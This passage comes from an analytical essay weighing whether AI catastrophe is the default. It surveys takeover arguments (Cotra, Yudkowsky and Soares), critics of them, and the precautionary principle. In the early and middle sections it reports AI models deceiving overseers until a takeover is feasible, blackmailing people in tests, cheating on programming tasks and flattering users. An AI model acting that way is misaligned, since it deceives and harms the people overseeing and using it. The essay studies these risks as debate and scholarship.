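Cotra simplified the story by having Magma train Alex in one giant run and deploy it into a world that AI had hardly changed. She thought it more likely that companies would keep improving their models over years of use, as they do now, which gives people more chances to notice trouble. The effect of reward on a model is also uncertain. Reward strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, which may not be a desire for reward. Cotra allows for this, but her argument then depends on the claim that most motives a model could have would favour a takeover once one was feasible. Formal results on power-seeking bear on how many possible goals would favour a takeover, but they can't show which goals training will produce. The argument would not hold for a model that had acquired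 a strong aversion to seizing power.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on alien goals

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), give the best-known version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Cotra describes a model that deceives people because it is rewarded for doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares make the broader claim that developers cannot choose what an AI will want at all.

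They argue that training selects for behaviour, and that many different motives can produce the same behaviour. An AI that has learned to paint a barn red may have no interest in red barns and instead like smooth arm movements, bright colours, approving looks from its owner or, most likely, a mixture of such things. All of these motives lead to a red barn in training, but they would lead to very different results if the AI became much more capable. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that modern chatbots similarly have strange drives that coincide with helpfulness only under typical conditions.

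The next claim is that the resulting goals will be practically impossible to predict and almost certainly different from ours. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that AIs may have alien motives but is less sure that this is fatal. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that such AIs might be reliable enough in practice, even when they have a chance to take power. Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on this.

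Finally, a far more capable AI with other goals would destroy humanity even if it did not hate people. As Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast, if AIs don't care about people and are using the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". *Resources for Chapter 5*, also in the supplement, argues that an AI would have no use for people, because they are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and that it is unlikely to care about them even slightly. Soares adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be a real rival to the first, and that killing them may be easier than guarding against that.

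A commenter on that post put the chance of billions of deaths after a takeover nearer 50% than 99%. The commenter estimated that killing everybody would increase an AI's resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion, and that keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI by about a month. If the gain is that small, even a faint preference for keeping people alive could outweigh it. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore depends heavily on the word "slightly", which their claim about unpredictable goals does not obviously support. A jumble of motives from training on human writing and approval might well include some weak concern for people.

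### Separating the machine from the response

The claims about training, unpredictable goals and side effects describe what an AI would be like by default. The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a warning about what happens if someone builds a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, with modern methods. Whether anyone will build one, and whether engineers get only one try at making it safe, are questions about how people respond. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, stresses this division in a defence of the book. He says Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote it, regard the title claim as an easy call, but not the question of whether humanity will build superintelligence soon. He writes that their hope, like their warning, is conditional, since people could stop.

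Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that superintelligence will, with high probability, kill everyone "if we proceed on the current trajectory". This is a claim about the most probable outcome, not only the worst case. They deny relying on the precautionary principle, the family of rules that call for action against a serious possible harm before it is proven. They think rushing ahead may suit the vast majority of technologies, but that AI is an exception.

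A review of the book that Harms discusses shows how much the division matters. Its author, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, estimates a 90% chance that people build AI that could plausibly seize power, a 30% chance that ordinary training leaves it dangerously misaligned, a 30% chance that further research fails to fix this, a 40% chance that people don't shut the AI down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that it can then defeat humanity. The chance of catastrophe from misalignment is

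0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026.

Research and shutting down are both ways of responding to the danger. Without them, the same figures would give 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 22%, more than eight times as much. Even then, disaster would not be the default, because the reviewer thinks ordinary training will probably be enough. This is the reviewer's main disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares about the AI itself.

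Harms objects that multiplying the probabilities of stages can make almost anything look improbable, because people tend to give each stage a middling probability and forget other routes to the same outcome. For example, someone could use an obedient AI to make a biological weapon, or people could lose control gradually without any takeover. The warning is fair, but it gives no reason to prefer any particular higher estimate.

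### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares support their claim about training by comparing it with natural selection. Evolution selected prehistoric humans for passing on their genes, and they did so fairly well. Their descendants then invented birth control, and birth rates collapsed. Natural selection had given people appetites that led to children under ancestral conditions, but not a desire to have as many children as possible.

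Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate human work, reject the comparison between evolution and AI training in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They argue that natural selection can alter only the genome, which contains nothing that an organism learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts all the numbers that determine the network's behaviour to improve its score. They liken evolution to training a program that goes on to train a network, where surprises are to be expected. They see gradient descent as closer to learning in a human brain, which has fairly predictable results. For example, people who grow up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

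*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* instead compares training to the work of a breeder, who chooses which animals reproduce to get a particular trait. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope disputes a related prediction drawn from evolution, that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead of the safeguards on them, as human abilities did once culture took off. He argues that human progress sped up because people found a way to pass on knowledge that had previously died with each individual. Developers already avoid that waste by putting their computing power into a single large model, so he expects no similar leap in AI.

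Defenders of the evolution analogy concede some of its details. A reply to *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* grants that it is somewhat sloppy to call genetic fitness evolution's objective, but maintains that natural selection is still a reasonable analogy for misalignment. Harms agrees that evolution has different dynamics and describes the comparison as a way to give uninformed readers an intuition, alongside the book's simpler arguments. S.K.'s line-by-line reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, answers the example about lending with that of extramarital affairs, which are still common in societies that condemn them.

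The critics are right that developers have much finer control than evolution had, so the history of birth control can't show that trained AIs will probably end up with the wrong goals. It shows only that selecting for a result need not produce something that aims at it. But the barn example doesn't depend on evolution. Two motives that produce the same behaviour on every training example earn the same score, however finely gradient descent adjusts the network. Developers can narrow the possibilities by training on more varied situations, as they already do. But they can't safely include a real opportunity to take over the world, and the argument is about what an AI would do with one.

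### Whether the theory can be tested

Barnett and colleagues also argue that a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence cannot be falsified in practice. They wrote in November 2025 that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers repeatedly train chatbots to sound friendly, so friendly talk is not much evidence of friendly motives. Barnett and colleagues respond that, by the same reasoning, one could suspect a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office of planning to poison everybody, but most people would want some specific evidence first.

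Yudkowsky and Soares cite six kinds of bad behaviour by AI as specific evidence for their view, including models that blackmailed people in tests, a model that cheated on programming tasks, and chatbots that flattered users or fed their delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are rare and recognisably human vices, which fit "human drives" better than alien ones. S.K. notes that one version of ChatGPT developed a fixation on spirals, which looks less human. But under both theories we would expect models that learned from human writing to show human vices, so the list is weak evidence for either theory over the other.

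The same is true of good behaviour. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AIs have alien drives and that ordinary training makes them benevolent. If the chance that today's chatbots would be mostly friendly is 95% on the alien theory and 99% on the other, seeing that they are friendly lowers the probability of the alien theory only from 50% to 49%. If the chance on the alien theory were only 30%, its probability would fall to 23%. So the strength of the evidence depends on what the theory implied beforehand. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of deciding what their theory implied afterwards, since the two did not predict that AI with today's language skills would be easy to make friendly. S.K. defends the alien theory by arguing that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by trying to take over.

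Yudkowsky and Soares accept that current models provide some evidence against their view. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* discusses an experiment in which researchers trained models to write flawed code and found that the models also began to call themselves Nazis. If bad traits come together, good ones may too, and developers might get many by training for one. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a positive update, "albeit a minor one". They doubt that the model's learned concept of "goodness" matches actual goodness, or that this concept would govern the model's behaviour as it became more capable.

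*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to the Mechanize essay, accepts that the case for doom is unfalsifiable and has little empirical support, but points out that this doesn't make it wrong. Estimates of the risk then depend largely on how much weight one gives theory over experience. This seems right, and it counts against confidence on either side. A lack of tests is no reason to think the danger is small, and it can't justify calling a good outcome vanishingly unlikely. Harms himself thinks non-experts are making a mistake if they become as pessimistic as the book's authors after reading it. He says the authors' pessimism comes from years spent looking for solutions and finding none. Readers can't examine that experience for themselves, and it is evidence of how hard the problem is for those who tried, but others may find it easier.

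## The view that people correct course

Harms, Yudkowsky and Soares stress how hard it would be to make a superintelligence safe. Other writers argue that predictions of disaster usually leave out too much of what people will do to prevent it. On this view, societies normally notice problems and deal with them, so a prediction that omits their response does not describe the default outcome.

### Sleepwalk bias

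In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), Stefan Schubert named the error of predicting a catastrophe without allowing for people's efforts to prevent it. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert a revolution, forecasts of environmental ruin and exhausted resources, and the Year 2000 bug. He thinks that in most of these cases a catastrophe could have happened if people had not worked hard to prevent it.

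Schubert suggests two causes. One is that anyone can extend a trend of rising population or falling oil reserves, but predicting how farmers, prospectors and ministers will respond takes far more thought. The other is that people state warnings as forecasts, often without noticing the difference. They may also have a motive, since a warning about what happens if nobody acts is easy to ignore when everybody knows that somebody will. A forecast that disaster is probable, all things considered, is more likely to move people.

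Schubert is more cautious than some optimists. A commenter on his post quoted the cartoonist Scott Adams, who holds that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. Schubert replied that his point is only one reason to lower estimates of danger, and that stronger reasons might justify raising them. People who study existential risk may share the bias, or may have thought about it enough to overcorrect. He also warns that optimistic predictions may defeat themselves just as alarming ones do, so it would be dangerous to treat sleepwalk bias as a reason to do less about existential risk.

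The argument's main weakness is its evidence. One commenter listed disasters that people failed to prevent: the First World War, which diplomats had over a month to avert; Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union while still at war with Britain; the Titanic, whose crew had more than two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats; and the 2008 financial crisis. Schubert answered that he had never denied such cases, and claimed only that people expect them more often than they happen. But that is a claim about averages, and as another commenter pointed out, his examples are not a representative sample. It would be just as easy to name four successes whether people had averted 60 or 95 of the last 100 disasters that experts forecast.

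A proper test of sleepwalk bias would collect every forecast of disaster from some period and compare the forecasters' probabilities with the number of disasters that followed. It would also have to separate dangers that people averted from dangers that were never real, because a forecaster who exaggerates the danger will look too pessimistic without having underestimated anybody's response. Nobody seems to have assembled such a sample, so the bias remains a plausible hypothesis with some good illustrations.

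After reading the comments, Schubert added a list of conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. The catastrophe may arrive too fast for people to react, or be hard to observe. It may be visible but less pressing to voters than their immediate concerns, as with climate change. Conflict, or the temptation to leave the work to others, may stop people from cooperating. The problem may also be technically harder than it first seemed. He suspects people expect roughly the same amount of sleepwalking everywhere, when the amount varies a great deal from one danger to another.

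This list makes his argument less reassuring about AI. Schubert himself gives artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) as a possible example of a danger that is hard to observe. The danger is also hard to observe in Cotra's story, where a model behaves well until it can take over, and there events move fast and companies are racing each other. Someone could accept everything Schubert says and still expect people to sleepwalk into that disaster.

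### Resilience and ingenuity

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky tried to explain why people's responses to danger should usually succeed. He contrasted anticipation with resilience. Anticipation means predicting particular dangers and preventing them, while resilience means being able to cope with harm after it appears, learn from it and recover. Wildavsky accepted that anticipation works well when a danger is probable and well understood. But he argued that most dangers are neither, and that money spent on preventing the wrong one is wasted, whereas wealth, knowledge and adaptable institutions are useful against any danger, including those nobody foresaw.

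The economist Julian Simon made a related argument about natural resources in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), whose title refers to human ingenuity. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which leads people to use less of it, look for more and invent substitutes. Simon thought they generally ended up better off than if the shortage had never occurred. No government needs to plan this, so it is an especially clear example of people correcting course in the ordinary way.

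Both arguments are strongest when harm happens in separate events, such as bridges collapsing one at a time. Simon's mechanism also depends on prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises and buyers notice at once, but no market charges a laboratory for the risk that its research will cause a pandemic.

Optimists most often cite the famine forecasts of the 1960s. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever crash programmes governments began, so his forecast already allowed for their response. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere did kill many people that decade, but far fewer than Ehrlich expected. One reason was the Green Revolution, in which farmers in Asia and Latin America adopted short-stemmed wheat and rice that could carry heavier heads of grain when given more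 fertiliser and water. India's wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

Part of this was an ordinary response, since farmers planted the new seed because it was profitable and kept planting it without a campaign. But the seed came from plant breeders whom the Rockefeller Foundation had begun funding in Mexico in the 1940s, and from a rice institute that the Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up in the Philippines in 1960 to grow more food. During a severe drought, the Indian government shipped in 18,000 tonnes of Mexican seed. These were specific countermeasures against hunger. Private seed companies might eventually have bred similar plants, but nobody can say how much later.

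The Green Revolution shows that a forecast should include countermeasures already under way, though not that markets alone would have prevented famine. The breeding programme was more than twenty years old when Ehrlich's book appeared, so the book can't have prompted the development of the new seed. Anyone predicting the next decade's harvests in 1965 had good reason to look at the breeders' work, which they would have missed by only extending the curve of population against food.

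### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Wildavsky thought that richer societies are generally safer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model a version of this idea mathematically. They ask whether a civilisation can survive indefinitely if its inventions keep getting more dangerous.

In the model, technology A sets the most that a society could consume. The society actually consumes a share x of that and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky product or paying for a system that detects pandemics early. The hazard rate δ is the chance of an existential catastrophe per year:

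δ = k × Aᵅ × xᵝ

Here k is a constant, α is how steeply the hazard rises with technology, and β is how steeply it falls as people give up consumption. In the paper's simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard, while halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology and spent all the gains on safety would consume as much as before and face half the hazard.

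Whether it would want to do so depends on how much people value additional consumption. An extra thousand dollars a year matters a great deal to a poor family and very little to a rich one, but the rich family has at least as much to lose by dying. The number γ measures how fast the value of extra consumption declines. A planner who wants the best outcome for everyone buys safety until the last sacrifice costs as much welfare as it saves, which happens when

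δ = C¹⁻ᵞ ÷ (β × V),

where C is consumption and V is the value of civilisation's future. If γ is more than 1, consumption can add only a limited amount to welfare, so V levels off as people get richer, while C¹⁻ᵞ keeps shrinking. With the authors' value of 1.5, which they take as a central estimate from economic research, a fourfold rise in consumption eventually halves the hazard.

While a society is poor, no sacrifice of consumption for safety is worth making, so the hazard rises with technology. It starts to fall only once people are rich enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists use for pollution. It would mean that the present is a uniquely dangerous period, in which people can already destroy themselves but are not yet willing to give up much consumption to avoid it.

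If X is the total hazard over all future time, the chance of never having a catastrophe is e⁻ˣ, which is above zero only if X is finite. In the simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today, rises by 2% a year for about 25 years, and then declines, eventually by 0.4% a year. The rise adds about 0.03 to X. If the hazard fell by 0.4% a year throughout the decline, that period would add about 0.41, making the chance of survival e⁻⁰·⁴⁴, or 64%. The paper's figure is about 65%. Catastrophe is therefore not the default in this simulation, but its chance is still roughly one in three, even though the planner makes the best possible choices. The 0.1% starting hazard is an assumption taken from earlier work on climate economics.

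Some parameter values reverse the result:

- If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1 divided by time. That is too slow, for the same reason that inventions with a risk of 1% divided by n make disaster certain in the end. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero, and catastrophe is again certain eventually.
- If β is no greater than α, the society can't reduce the hazard even by spending every gain in output on safety. It can become safe only by letting consumption fall towards nothing, which would be a disaster in itself. In an earlier version of the paper, Aschenbrenner likewise warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and research yields diminish quickly.

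Halting technology doesn't help in this model either, because society would then face today's hazard forever. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Faster growth is safer because it shortens the dangerous period, but the gain is modest. A ten-year leap forward would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In a revision of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

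That conclusion is less secure if the danger comes from the act of inventing, as with Bostrom's urn. If doubling the pace of invention doubles the yearly danger, the total danger on the way to any given level of technology stays the same, because getting there takes half as long. If doubling the pace more than doubles the yearly danger, faster invention increases the total, at least until people start spending money on safety.

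The most doubtful part of the model is the planner, because rival governments and companies make the real decisions about dangerous technology, and each bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe. A contributor to *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that countries spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, and that this fear doesn't fade as they get richer. People do buy more safety for themselves as their incomes rise, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) judges that the data seem consistent with this general shift towards safety. But protection from a global catastrophe is the kind of public good that Nielsen says markets undersupply. Trammell and Aschenbrenner quote an estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly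 a millionth of its output. They think the true sacrifice was much larger, because the estimate omits what people give up through regulation and through spending with several purposes.

The planner also has to know about the hazard in time. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a case in which a powerful AI's values become fixed before anyone realises that growth is raising the risk, so the safety measures never come. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their result depends on policy being good, now or eventually, and that severe, lasting policy failures could overturn it. Their model treats specific countermeasures as part of what a wealthy society normally buys. It gives a good reason to expect people to demand more safety as they get richer, but it assumes that the political system will provide it.

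### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are similarly optimistic about AI, without relying on a planner. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe what they regard as the median outcome, which is close to what a default claim should be about. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs. They intend the essay as both prediction and advice, because they believe that treating AI as a normal technology would help keep it one.

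"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will change society slowly because a discovery takes effect in stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations change their rules and routines to suit. A better model speeds up only the first stage. The paper cites about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children. Most still relied on statistical techniques that were decades old, partly because it is hard to test a more complex model for every situation it will meet. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

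Narayanan and Kapoor developed the argument in a guide published in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They pointed out that almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" model, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. They also argued that people can control AI without aligning it, by placing limits outside the system that it can't remove by improving its own design. This differs from the claim that ordinary training makes AI well behaved by default, because outside limits are supposed to work even if training fails.

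Experience with programming gives the argument some support. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview in the magazine Persuasion, Narayanan says that AI now writes most code but the number of software engineers is still growing. People still decide what to build, check the result and answer for it when it fails. This evidence about jobs shows that people remain involved in work that AI can do, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they could stop an AI that was trying to escape their control.

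The most detailed reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the writer Scott Alexander and others. The same group had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself. They argue that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious users, while the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The two figures presumably count different kinds of use, so neither shows how much doctors depend on AI.

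The reply's more important point about disaster is that AI companies would face none of the delays that hold up a hospital. They are skilled at using AI, face little regulation and can put a new model to work on their own research as soon as it exists. Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, but a company that lets a model run its experiments has deployed it, even if no customer ever sees it. Slow adoption across the economy is good evidence that jobs and living standards will change gradually, but weak evidence against a takeover that starts inside one laboratory.

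Narayanan and Kapoor had already made a similar distinction for deliberate misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they explain that slow adoption doesn't protect against attackers, who can use a new capability without first reorganising a company. Safety then depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more, and on resilience in Wildavsky's sense. They prefer resilience to keeping powerful models from most people, because freely available models are only months behind the best ones and a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat the restrictions.

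Their main precedent is computer security. For years, anyone could download automated tools that found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders, who knew their own systems better than attackers did, used the same tools to make those systems safer. Even so, there was a period in which fifteen-year-olds could take down major websites. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they "don't think the AI transition will be smooth by default", and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. Resilience might be an ordinary kind of policy, but it needs money and planning, which they say the US government has so far been poor at providing.

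Change could also stop being gradual. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a 2026 talk at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" some such break occurs, and acknowledged that AI was advancing very rapidly at AI research itself. He still did not expect any single laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work.

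The AI Futures Project expects AI self-improvement within two to ten years and agrees that it would be gradual, with no sudden jump. But gradual change can still happen faster than legislators can act. In the Persuasion interview, Narayanan says that after social media began to have large effects, it took well over a decade for researchers to catch up and policymakers to take notice. A delay that long would leave time to correct mistakes if AI took thirty years to transform society, but if it took five, researchers and policymakers would have to respond several times faster than they did to social media.

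## The view that developers must prove safety whatever the default

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with their critics about how likely an AI disaster is. Others hold that governments needn't settle such questions before restricting a technology. In their view, if the possible harm is grave enough, developers should have to show that it won't happen, even if it is unlikely.

The idea entered law through environmental policy. West Germany adopted a forerunner of the precautionary principle in the mid-1970s, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that at least 14 international documents contain some version of it. The versions differ greatly. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage, but the declaration doesn't specify who bears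 the burden of proof. Under the Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of environmentalists issued in 1998, whoever proposes an activity bears that burden.

### Heeding the worse prediction

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the view its best-known moral defence in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argues that when predictions about a technology conflict, people should give more weight to the bad one. His reason is that evolution proceeds by small steps and can tolerate mistakes, while modern technology makes large changes quickly and gathers momentum that makes them hard to correct later. He also thinks nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of humanity. In his view, a statesman may risk everything to escape a great evil, but not to improve a life that is already tolerable.

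Jonas knew that a prediction of disaster might look foolish if people heeded it and prevented the disaster. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," he writes, in a passage quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith*, and he thinks it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards. He therefore means his prophecies as warnings rather than forecasts. But people can make frightening predictions about almost any course of action, including a ban, and they can't use his rule to decide which ones deserve attention.

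In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to say when this kind of caution is rational. He uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied to every decision, maximin would be absurd, since it would stop people crossing the road to buy a newspaper. Following John Rawls, Gardiner limits it to decisions in which people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. He also requires the threats to be realistic.

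Suppose a company wants to sell a preservative that would make bread slightly cheaper, but biologists think there is a credible chance, which they can't measure, that it would make many people infertile. Without the preservative, the worst that can happen is that bread costs what it does now. A regulator can refuse it without knowing whether the chance of harm is 1% or 0.01%. If the preservative would also prevent a famine, the gain matters a great deal and refusal also has an unacceptable outcome, so Gardiner's conditions no longer hold. Advanced AI is closer to the famine case for anyone who expects it to cure major diseases.

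### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) base their case on probability theory in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They define ruin as an irreversible loss, such as a gambler's bankruptcy or the extinction of a species, and argue that people shouldn't average such a loss with possible gains.

A simple bet shows why. Each round, a gambler stakes everything, with a 90% chance of doubling the money and a 10% chance of losing it all. The average gain per round is 80%, so a gambler who looks only at averages would keep playing. After 20 rounds the average fortune is about 127,000 times the original stake, but 88% of gamblers have nothing, and those who went broke early could not play the later rounds, when the stakes were larger.

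Because ruin is permanent, Taleb and colleagues treat its harm as infinite. Any probability of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. They reject the usual practice of waiting for evidence of harm, because that evidence would be the disaster itself. They also think doubts about scientific models are a reason for more caution. Someone who distrusts climate models, for example, should consider a wider range of outcomes possible, including ruinous ones.

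Taleb and colleagues would require developers to prove safety only when harm could spread across the world. A reactor accident can be terrible, but its effects are local and well studied, so governments can weigh the risks and benefits of small amounts of nuclear power in the ordinary way. Genetically modified crops can breed with wild plants, and nobody could then recall the altered genes. By 2014, almost 90% of maize and 94% of soybeans in the United States were genetically modified, so a hidden fault would reach nearly everyone. Traditional breeders also changed their crops, but slowly and in one place at a time, so harmful varieties could die out locally. Taleb and colleagues therefore call for severe limits on modified crops.

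The bet is a good argument against taking the same ruinous risk again and again. But, as with Bostrom's urn, repetition makes disaster certain only if the risk doesn't fall quickly enough. Treating ruin as infinitely harmful is a bigger problem, because if a ban on modified crops had even a tiny chance of leading to famine, war and extinction, its expected harm would be infinite too, and the calculation would give no reason to prefer either choice.

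Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating some risks as "practically of probability zero", such as the natural variations that the Earth has survived for three billion years. But then a long safe record is evidence of safety, and the question becomes how long a record modified crops need. Farmers have grown them commercially since the 1990s. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on the market were riskier to human health than conventional crops. Two decades is much shorter than three billion years, but it should still count as some evidence of safety.

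### Precaution against precaution

Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle and thinks it is sensible to spend money to guard against a small chance of disaster. He objects to strong versions because every choice, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so the principle "leads in no directions at all". For example, a regulator who must avoid any step that might cause serious harm can't approve a genetically modified crop that might be dangerous, but can't ban it either if it might feed hungry people.

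Sunstein attributes the precautionary principle's appeal to habits of mind that make people notice some risks and overlook others. People dislike losing what they have more than they value an equal gain, so they notice the harm a new drug might do and overlook the illness it might cure. They think of nature as kind. They fear dangers that come easily to mind, and they stop asking how likely an outcome is when it is frightening enough.

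The philosopher Daniel Steel answers with a requirement of proportionality in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). A version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also forbid it, and among the precautions that pass this test, people should prefer the one with the fewest harmful side effects. If a regulator bans a crop whenever somebody can imagine it causing a catastrophe, the standard of evidence is too low, because somebody can also imagine the ban causing one, and the same standard would then forbid the ban. The regulator might instead require a plausible mechanism for the harm. If there is such a mechanism for the crop and none for the ban, the principle recommends the ban without also forbidding it. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster writes that scholars on all sides accept a similar limit, that precaution is warranted only against a realistic possibility.

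This largely answers the objection that the principle leads to paralysis, but it makes the principle depend more on probability than its supporters suggest. Although Steel doesn't ask for numerical probabilities, a regulator who follows him has to compare the evidence for one danger with the evidence for another.

### A conflict of rules

Peterson (2006) goes further in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, arguing that no version of the principle can be a reasonable rule for decisions that may have fatal outcomes. Stewart (2024) restates Peterson's first proof in words in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*. Under the version of the principle that the proof attacks, the option less likely to end in catastrophe should be chosen, and options equally likely to do so should be treated as equally good. The rival rule is that, other things being equal, a lower chance of a bad outcome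 is better.

Two designs for a power station might each have a 1% chance of catastrophe. Design A has a 60% chance of frequent blackouts and a 39% chance of running smoothly, and Design B has those two chances reversed. Under the precautionary rule, the designs are equally good. But B is plainly better, so nobody can consistently accept both the rule and that judgment.

The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem defends the principle against Peterson's proof in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017). He mainly objects that the proof assumes people can compare every probability and every value, when precaution is meant for cases in which they can't. Stewart shows that the conflict remains without that assumption. A simpler defence, which Stewart allows, is to drop the clause about ties and let ordinary outcomes decide between options with the same chance of catastrophe.

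Peterson's second proof shows that a version without that clause conflicts with another plausible condition, roughly that a large enough improvement in ordinary outcomes can make up for a small enough increase in the chance of catastrophe. Taleb and colleagues would reject this condition when the catastrophe is ruin. But then they must prefer a power station that is certain to cause blackouts to one that never does, if the reliable one raises the chance of ruin by one in a trillion. Few people would accept that, so the proof is a good reason to give catastrophe great weight instead of absolute priority.

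### Worst-case thinking

In *Worst-Case Thinking*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2010) criticizes the habit of imagining the worst outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He argues that this habit leads people to consider only the drawbacks of an action, and that it rewards ignorance, because the less people know, the more they can imagine. It can also be used to support either side of any dispute. In the spring of 2010, aviation authorities grounded flights because ash from an Icelandic volcano might bring down aircraft, but the same reasoning could have justified flying, because patients might die if organs for transplant didn't arrive.

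One of Schneier's readers replied that nobody has a usable probability for nearly unique events, and that inventing one can be worse than admitting ignorance. Another pointed to the oil then spilling into the Gulf of Mexico, the kind of accident the industry had dismissed as unthinkable. These are good reasons to study worst cases, but not to treat them as certain.

Schneier thinks that anyone who proposes a change should have to justify it, but he rejects the demand that they prove a nightmare scenario impossible. The burden of proof (who must produce the evidence) is separate from the standard of proof (how much evidence is enough). Nobody can prove that a nightmare scenario is impossible, so a government that requires that has in effect banned the technology.

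### Drugs and ladders

In most countries a company can sell a new ladder without asking permission. If the ladder collapses, the buyer can sue, and officials may order a recall. Drug companies must show that a drug is safe before they can sell it. The United States introduced this rule in 1938, after a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. In 1962 it also began to require proof that drugs work. Companies test a drug on animals, then on a few volunteers, and then on larger groups of patients.

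The system works because companies can prove safety without exposing everyone to the danger. Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, describes a 2006 London trial in which six healthy volunteers became critically ill after taking a new antibody. Tests on monkeys had not revealed this danger. The safeguards did not protect the volunteers, but they kept the drug from reaching thousands of patients.

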